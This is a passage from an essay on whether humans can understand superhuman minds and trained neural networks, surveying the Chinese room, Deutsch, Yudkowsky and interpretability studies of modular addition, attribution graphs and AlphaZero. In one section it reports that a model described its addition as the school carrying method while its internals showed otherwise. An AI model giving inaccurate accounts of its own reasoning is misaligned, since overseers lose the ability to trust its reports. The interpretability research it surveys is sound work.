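to produce a single fragment. A reply of 500 fragments would take her about 32 million years. If she wrote 1,000 weights on each side of every sheet of paper, her notebook would be about 50 kilometres thick. Many large networks use only some of their weights for each fragment, which would shorten the work but still leave far too much for one lifetime.

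If all eight billion people on earth shared the work perfectly, they could produce a fragment about every four minutes, but doing the calculation wouldn't teach any of them why the network chose it. A person working alone for 63,000 years wouldn't learn why either. To find out what would happen if one weight were different, she would have to redo much of the calculation. Similarly, someone can run rule 30 without being able to say why its middle column looks random.

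In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another according to simple rules. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

### The Chinese room

In the best-known thought experiment of this kind, the philosopher John Searle (1980, *Minds, brains, and programs*) imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

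Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. Many philosophers and computer scientists replied that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know that one of the symbols meant "hamburger". Some critics think the man's head would then contain two minds, only one of which would understand Chinese.

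The universality argument depends more on whether the man in Searle's Chinese room understands than on whether the whole system does, and Searle and most of his critics agree that the man does not. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this objection to Greg Egan, arguing that even if a person spent billions of years emulating a superintelligence with pencil and paper, the understanding would belong to the whole system and not to her.

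Tim Crane argued that if the man in John Searle's Chinese room memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. But he would be learning from the people and things around him, as anyone learns a language, and he could do that without the rules.

So carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it, and the last of the four premises is false. But Egan may not need that premise, because he also says that all reasoning minds use the same basic general-purpose tools. On this reading, we would learn the aliens' theories from definitions, examples and arguments, and the notebook would hold whatever did not fit in our heads. The Chinese room does not refute this version, but Turing's theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem is about following rules and nobody has proved anything similar about learning explanations.

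### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a separate argument that people can create an explanation for anything that has one. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend this argument. Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software. He argued that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware can be worse than another mind's only in speed and memory, and technology can add both. Even if some people were born without a part of the brain needed for mathematical insight, he said, an artificial device could replace it. The missing part would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and the device could calculate the right signals.

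An implant of this kind would avoid the problem with the Chinese room, because it would become part of the person. But someone who needs an implant to understand a theory cannot understand it with the brain she was born with. McGinn also made an exception for enhanced brains, so he and Deutsch differ on this point mainly over whose limits they are describing.

In his argument about software, Deutsch mostly attacks the alternative view, suggested by the astronomer Martin Rees, that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference. If they lack something computers could not supply, he argued, then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing that is believing in the supernatural. According to Scientific American's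 *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he likens this belief to attributing natural events to the whims of gods.

Deutsch's comparison with gods does not follow from what Rees said. An event that humans cannot explain might obey exact laws that some other mind could state, in which case it would not be supernatural. The comparison makes sense only if no possible mind could explain the event. To get from "inexplicable to us" to "inexplicable to everyone", Deutsch has to assume that humans can explain whatever any mind can, which is what he set out to show.

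Deutsch gave Patel a better argument, that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should be able to explain why, because otherwise one could say it about any problem. He compared unexplained claims like this to the theory that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting prepared remarks, which nobody could immediately disprove either. Mathematicians, by contrast, have proved that there are questions no program can answer. Deutsch added that even if a law of physics contained a function that no program could calculate, and physicists lost some predictions as a result, they could still understand the law by writing it down and studying the function's properties.

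This is a fair reply to someone who says only that there might be things we can't understand. But Deutsch's claim needs an explanation by the same standard, and nobody understands well enough how people create explanations to say that the method has no gaps. He described his view to Patel as a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

The science journalist John Horgan, who wrote the Scientific American article, offers quantum mechanics as a counterexample, since physicists accept it because it works, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if one accepts many worlds. Horgan objected in 2011 that very few other physicists found that interpretation compelling. *Nature*'s 2025 survey suggests that more physicists favor it than Horgan implied, though they are still a minority.

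### Differences between people

If there is a single threshold and people are past it, everyone should be able to understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel doubted this. He cited an adult literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could learn quantum computing.

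Deutsch said that anyone without serious brain damage can understand anything, given time. He thought that being unable to read official forms was too common to be caused by a fault in people's brains, and attributed it to culture and motivation. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, however, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak when they had to migrate. People who cannot read official forms would have to learn many other habits of thought before they could understand quantum computing, but he saw no other obstacle.

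Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as one person's scores on different days. This suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that adoptive parents might unconsciously respond to some feature of appearance that twins share, and that the way they treat the child might affect IQ. Patel found it hard to believe that parents in different families would all respond in the same way to a feature that researchers had missed.

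Patel's explanation of the scores is more plausible, but the scores do not settle the argument. Two universal computers can run at very different speeds, and an IQ test does not measure what someone could understand after 30 years of good teaching. Refuting the idea of a single threshold would require finding healthy people who could not learn a subject even with unlimited time, help and motivation. Nobody can run that experiment, so Patel's evidence cannot refute Deutsch's claim. For the same reason, we can infer very little from the claim about what any actual person will manage to understand.

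Another of Deutsch's answers causes more trouble for his view. He guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone changed its neurons to hold the right program. If so, an ape's hardware is already good enough, and the important difference between apes and people is in their software. Turing's theorem shows that there is nothing beyond universal hardware, but it leaves open whether some other software could be better than ours at understanding things.

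### Insights that need a larger mind

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view to Egan. He believes that some insights are impossible without a brain of sufficient size and design, that human brains are not the best possible, and that there is probably no maximum. His example is the Rubik's cube, from which people learn general ideas, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces while leaving almost everything else in place. He would bet that no one could teach these ideas to a chimpanzee.

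Yudkowsky also mentions the Busy Beaver numbers. The Nth number is the most steps that a Turing machine with N states can run on a blank tape before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can calculate all of them, which he takes as a loose hint that there will always be new insights to find. He may be right, but this doesn't help his case against Egan, because the limit applies to large computers as well as small ones.

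A better reason to think that a mind's size matters is that understanding seems to require considering several things at once. One reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* objected that a mind without enough working memory cannot grasp complex relationships, however many separate steps it can follow. In Halford's experiment, people did no better than guessing when they had to relate five variables. Egan's notebook can store the variables, but the person using it still has to understand how they relate.

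People usually get around this by grouping things into chunks. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence* that people can divide only a tiny subset of the systems with this kind of structure into manageable chunks.

A simple model shows how tiny that subset could be. Suppose 16 switches control a lamp, each pattern of switches turns it on or off, and a person can relate four things at once. She can understand the lamp if the switches form four groups of four, each group gives a single yes or no, and the lamp depends only on those four answers. That takes five rules with four inputs each. Four inputs have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so there are 2¹⁶ possible rules and 2⁸⁰ ways to choose five of them. There are about 2.6 million ways to divide the switches into groups, so fewer than 2¹⁰² lamps fit this description.

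A mind that could relate eight things at once could understand a lamp whose switches form two groups of eight. Even if the groups are fixed and the lamp always lights when exactly one group's settings give a yes, there are 2⁵¹¹ different lamps. The person could understand fewer than one in 2⁴⁰⁹ of them in her way, although all of them have a simple structure for the larger mind.

She could still work out on paper whether any of these lamps would light, because she could break every rule down into steps with two inputs, but the intermediate results would mean nothing to her. With practice, she might learn to recognise a group of eight as one familiar chunk, as chess masters do with pieces. The model also gives every possible lamp equal weight, while many natural systems have a more convenient structure. So it shows that a slightly larger capacity could make a huge difference, but not how often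 it would.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, considers it misleading to say that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, a comparison often made by people who expect AI to become incomprehensible. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can express abstract ideas in language and improve on the tools of earlier generations. Vinding calls these steps from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but they cannot again go from having no theory of life to having one.

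He adds that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees arose through culture, long after the two lineages split, so the comparison overstates the role of individual brains.

Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything, while we already know a good deal about minds in general. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. We can use the star's energy to calculate the most computing it could do, and the speed of light to calculate how long its messages would take to reach other stars.

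These are good reasons to reject the comparison with chimpanzees as it stands. Unlike a chimpanzee, a person can ask what a strange machine is doing and test her answers. But knowing the limits on a star-sized computer tells us little about the ideas it could have. There may also be steps as important as the invention of language that we have not taken and cannot foresee, just as chimpanzees did not foresee language.

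Vinding's evidence from chess has a similar weakness. Beginners have a rating of about 300, the best human player reached 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. People therefore cover most of the range, although that player could expect to score less than 2% against a perfect opponent. Chess has a ceiling because nobody can do better than play perfectly, but the dispute is about whether understanding has one too.

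### What larger brains would add

Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), thinks his Principle of Computational Equivalence matters little for minds, though it might seem to support Egan's view. This is the principle that most systems past a low threshold are equally sophisticated. He thinks it matters little because brains do not carry out arbitrary computations well. They take in a great deal of information, pick out a few useful regularities, and decide what to do next. A larger brain could keep more of those regularities in mind, though computational irreducibility would eventually limit it too.

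Wolfram points out that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words, and suggests that a larger brain might use millions. It could follow more deeply nested sentences and notice connections between subjects that no one person has time to learn. It could probably also reach higher levels of abstraction, where each concept depends on others that are already abstract. He suspects that reaching these levels depends partly on education and partly on what a brain can handle.

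His evidence comes mostly from designing a programming language. He has watched users, including himself, spend months or years on particular cases before a more general idea suddenly became easy, and they could usually advance only one level at a time. A few ideas have stayed out of reach for most people. *Combinators*, for instance, are universal, meaning they can express any computation, and they need only a couple of symbols and rules for rearranging them, but almost nobody can read even addition written this way.

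Wolfram expects that a larger mind could give us a rough version of its ideas, as we do when we explain something to a five-year-old. Egan could answer that we would then ask for a slightly less rough version, and keep going. If each level of abstraction took a year to learn, a theory that rested on 1,000 levels would take a person 1,000 years. She could understand each level, but she would die long before reaching the top, and a student who took over from her would have to start again near the bottom.

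## What has been explained inside trained neural networks

Calculating a large language model's next word by hand would take thousands of years and explain nothing. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* have found much shorter explanations for some of what trained networks do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying the computations inside a network and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and says that most of the work so far achieves only part of this goal. The most complete explanations are of very small networks.

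### Adding on a clock face

In clock arithmetic, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The network, which had roughly 227,000 weights, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, although nobody had given it a method.

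The researchers worked out its method from the weights:

- It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113 for some whole number k. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
- It adds the two angles by means of the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
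- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the right answer.
- It does this for several values of k, adds up the scores, and picks the c with the highest total.

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12 numbers. To add 10 and 3 with k = 1, each number is worth 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to an angle of 30°, which is the number 1. The scores for all 12 candidates, with k = 1 and then with k = 5 as well, are:

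| Candidate c | 1 | 0 or 2 | 3 or 11 | 4 or 10 | 5 or 9 | 6 or 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score for k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well as it does. Adding the scores for k = 5 widens the gap, so that the best wrong answer has only half the right answer's total. On a clock with 113 numbers, the neighbours would be even closer for k = 1, scoring 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

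Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five values of k from its calculations, and slightly better than before when they instead removed all the other values.

The explanation also accounted for a sudden jump in accuracy during training. The network soon got all its practice sums right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The researchers could now measure how much of the clock method was present at each stage. It had grown steadily before the jump, which came while training was removing the memorised answers.

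Few people would have guessed that a network adds by using trigonometry, but anyone who remembers trigonometry from school can check the method. As with the microprocessor, the researchers lacked an explanation, although the problem looked like too much information. Reading all 227,000 weights would not have been enough without the idea of looking for circles. The explanation was not hard to believe once they had it, since others soon accepted it and built on it.

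### A different method in a similar network

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers. Some used the clock method, and others used a method the researchers call the pizza. The researchers had built the pizza networks with a simplified form of *attention*, the part of a network that moves information from one position in the text to another.

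The pizza method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on a 12-number clock, the halfway point is at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, which is again the position of the number 1. The method avoids multiplying the two inputs together, which the simplified networks could not easily do.

This method has a weakness that the clock method does not. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same halfway point, even though their sum is different. The networks mostly got around this by using several circles. When the researchers left one network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

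Small changes to a network's design could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method side by side, and some used more complicated methods without circles. So a correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that, at a higher level of description, both methods resemble the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by both 3 and 4. In the networks, each group of units favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found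 the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of network, one that generates images and had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

The higher-level description explains how networks add in general, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza algorithms.

### Features and attribution graphs

Language models are harder to explain, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. They therefore learn little about what the model is doing from knowing when one unit is active.

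In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic get around this problem by training a second network to imitate most of the calculations in the first. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of the second network's units inactive at any moment. These units are called *features*, and many of them respond to something a person can name. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. For example, they label a feature "Texas" if it responds to mentions of Texas.

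For a given prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features lead from the prompt to the model's next word. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributes to the second. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight that connects the two features, and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

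Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers can usually discard about 90% of the features and lose only about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. That often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, too many to take in at once, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

The diagram describes the imitation, so researchers have to test it on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features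 and activated "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using two routes at once.

### How one model adds and rhymes

The same model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produce the answer, 95.

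Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The diagram correctly showed which features mattered but didn't predict every result.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

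The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume had appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Reading the text alone might not have revealed the connection to addition.

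To study rhyming, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features before the second line began, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" before the line began, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

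This result surprised the researchers, but they accepted it once their tests supported it, so they did not reach an intuition limit. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because the model does not always plan ahead or because they missed some of the features.

### What the graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, it revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

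Some of the gaps arise because the imitation is inexact. An imitation of a smaller model chose the same next word fragment as the original for only half the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set of features reproduced the model's internal activity with an error of 21.7%, by the researchers' measure. The graphs show this missing part as error nodes, which feed into other features but are themselves unexplained. When a prompt asked for harmful software in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, the graph showed almost only error at those words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

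The graphs also do not explain attention. For each prompt, the researchers record where the model moves information, but not why it moves there. This matters a great deal for multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because the model had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

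The labels can be wrong too. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums, and found they had mislabelled several. For example, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 meant that the answer ends in 5. Features with vaguer meanings, such as those involved in refusing a request, have no complete list of cases to check them against.

Features may not match the concepts people want to use. Researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word.

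The researchers therefore still had too much information to take in, even after they had replaced units with more meaningful features. Pruning the graphs and grouping the features let them see parts of the answer. More time to read the graphs would not have helped them understand attention, because they still lacked an explanation for much of what it does.

### Networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to understand in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a network's weights to be zero, which left each unit with few connections to trace. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

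The researchers trained the networks on computer code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could still do the task. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

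Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Two are needed when one list is inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages their number over the text so far. If there are two opening brackets in ten word fragments, the average is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a single bracket. But if the inner list is long enough to spread the two brackets over 40 fragments, the average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should incorrectly use one closing bracket.

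Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict what the network would do in a new situation, which is what understanding requires. When they tried long lists, the network made exactly the mistake they had predicted, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took one researcher about a day.

The researchers overcame the problem of too much information by simplifying the network, but such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones with comparable abilities. The researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a leading model. They have begun training readable networks alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two. In one test, they changed the readable network's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated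 that change to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in small weight-sparse transformers. That fraction was far larger than in the ordinary networks tested, one of which had about 70 million weights.

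For large models, much of the effort has aimed to reduce human labour, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the field's most pressing challenge. A person who spent one minute on each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30 million features would need 57 years without a break. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to label the graphs. This would speed up the slowest part of the work but would not explain attention, which the graphs leave out. The labels would also need checking, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites new work on the pitfalls of evaluating AI agents that do this kind of research.

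### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A network may also contain ideas that nobody has had. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found that it had still developed many concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) then looked for concepts that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

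The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, and the network's activity in a chess position as another list, z. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. The researchers looked for a v that made v · z higher along the chosen sequence than along worse ones, and preferred a v with mostly zero entries. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it seemed to be present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

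Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. The players then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

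| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | After seeing the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, going from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers could not fully control the difficulty.

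In AlphaZero's solution to one of the first puzzles, White attacks with a bishop, Black's expected reply is to push a pawn, and the bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. Although this seems to waste a turn, the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which in one continuation makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square, but could explain the point of provoking the pawn after seeing AlphaZero's solution. The player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

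The grandmasters' difficulty looks more like a limit of intuition than any of the earlier cases do. They were experts at reading chess positions, but AlphaZero's moves often broke principles they had relied on for years, and one grandmaster called a plan "not natural". In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have learned the concept but fallen back on more familiar strategies.

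Another concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed the one in a similar puzzle afterwards, rejecting it because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. The researchers think teaching this concept may take more examples. They had already excluded concepts that another program could not learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

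## Whether a whole trained network can be understood in principle

The clock method of addition and AlphaZero's chess concepts are small parts of what two networks do. People disagree about whether anyone could explain a large network completely, partly because they are answering different questions:

- Does intelligence in general have principles that people can understand?
- Can people understand how one particular trained network works?
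- Can people explain everything that the network does?

People can understand some aspects of a system without understanding others. Biologists understand how inheritance works in general and know a good deal about how a fruit fly develops, but they cannot explain every turn a particular fly makes in the air.

### Fire and embers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "Probably" in *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give their reasons in another supplement, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, which compares intelligence to fire. Chemists know that heat lets the atoms in wood and air rearrange into more tightly bound combinations, which releases more heat. Someone who knows this can explain why smothering a fire puts it out. She can do so even though no two logs burn in exactly the same way, and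 people may never be able to look at a log and tell which fragment will become the first ember to float off to the west.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect intelligence to have principles because it shows regularities, as fire does. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, have no pattern to understand. Much the same genes that gave people brains for chipping stone axes also let them invent farming and nuclear reactors. If each of these skills had needed its own specialised part of the brain, there might be no general principles to find.

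However, the regularity might lie in how brains learn rather than in what they know. Someone can learn chess and Portuguese through the same process, though the two bodies of knowledge have little in common. The argument therefore supports a short theory of learning more strongly than a short theory of a mind that has already learned a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people have often been wrong to call something unknowable. Many scientists once believed in vitalism, the idea that chemistry and physics could never explain life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting "a vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Biochemists later explained how cells use energy and copy their genes without any such principle.

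This record is a good reason to distrust claims that something is unknowable just because it is mysterious now. But it can't include questions that people will never answer, since nobody can yet list those as failures. Explaining how life works in general was also enough to defeat vitalism, though no biologist can say what every molecule in a single cell is doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about individual networks. They grant that a large language model may have no description that is both complete and short, because the same behaviour could arise in a thousand places inside it for different reasons. They still think such a model works too consistently for its success to be chance, so there are reasons to discover. They believe the main reason people do not understand intelligence is that nobody has found the explanation yet, which is neither a quantity limit nor an intuition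 limit. For a single large model, they allow that the quantity limit might be permanent.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the hopeful view as a conjecture and argue that research into the workings of networks depends on it. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that "Everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge", if "within some explanatory complexity class", "is human-understandable". The weak principle covers only "Most important behaviour".

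A network has implicit explanatory knowledge if its calculations contain the steps of an explanation. For example, the clock network's calculations contain a method of addition. A network that had only memorised the answers would not have this knowledge. "Human-understandable" means understandable by people who have as much time as they need, good explanations, external memory and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask other researchers to make both principles precise and then prove or refute them. They do not define an explanatory complexity class themselves or argue that either principle is true. Without a definition, the strong principle is too easy to satisfy. Very small networks that add numbers could count as "some" class, and perhaps everything important about them is understandable. The principle becomes a substantial claim only if the class includes something like a large language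 model.

It would then resemble David Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything that has an explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as a model. It would also have the same main weakness, because nobody has proved a result about explanations like the one Turing proved about computations.

The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which are concepts that a network uses but nobody could ever translate into human terms. These would be a case of cognitive closure. The weak principle could still hold if there were a few of them, but the strong one would fail if even one mattered to the network's behaviour. Under both principles, time and better explanations can overcome the quantity limit and the intuition limit.

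### New words for what networks represent

Some of a network's concepts may be unfamiliar to people but still be understandable. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for such concepts. Its example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss games, and would need long descriptions without them. People who study networks may need a similar vocabulary.

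A new word can also stop people from assuming they already know what something means. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the network's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has studied.

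The researchers tried the idea on a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They invented new words and trained only the numbers for those words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Adding one new word to a prompt controlled the length of the answer, and adding another made answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. People could study that concept by reading what the model wrote when the word was in the prompt.

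A new word lets people treat a long description as a single chunk, so it helps with the quantity limit. Hewitt and colleagues agree with the objection that people can already describe any concept with enough existing words, but they ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A new word may also help with the intuition limit, if it keeps people from replacing a strange concept with a familiar one.

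But people can name a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. The words for length and variety conveyed human concepts to a machine, which may be much easier than conveying a machine's concepts to people. The grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero are better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, although their scores improved only modestly.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

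Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that anyone could compress what a capable network's weights do into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but they say a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to put good play into instruction books. Any short list leaves out many rules that would still improve a player's results. They expect a network that plays Go well to be about as complicated as good play itself, and a network that can do most of what people do to be even harder to compress.

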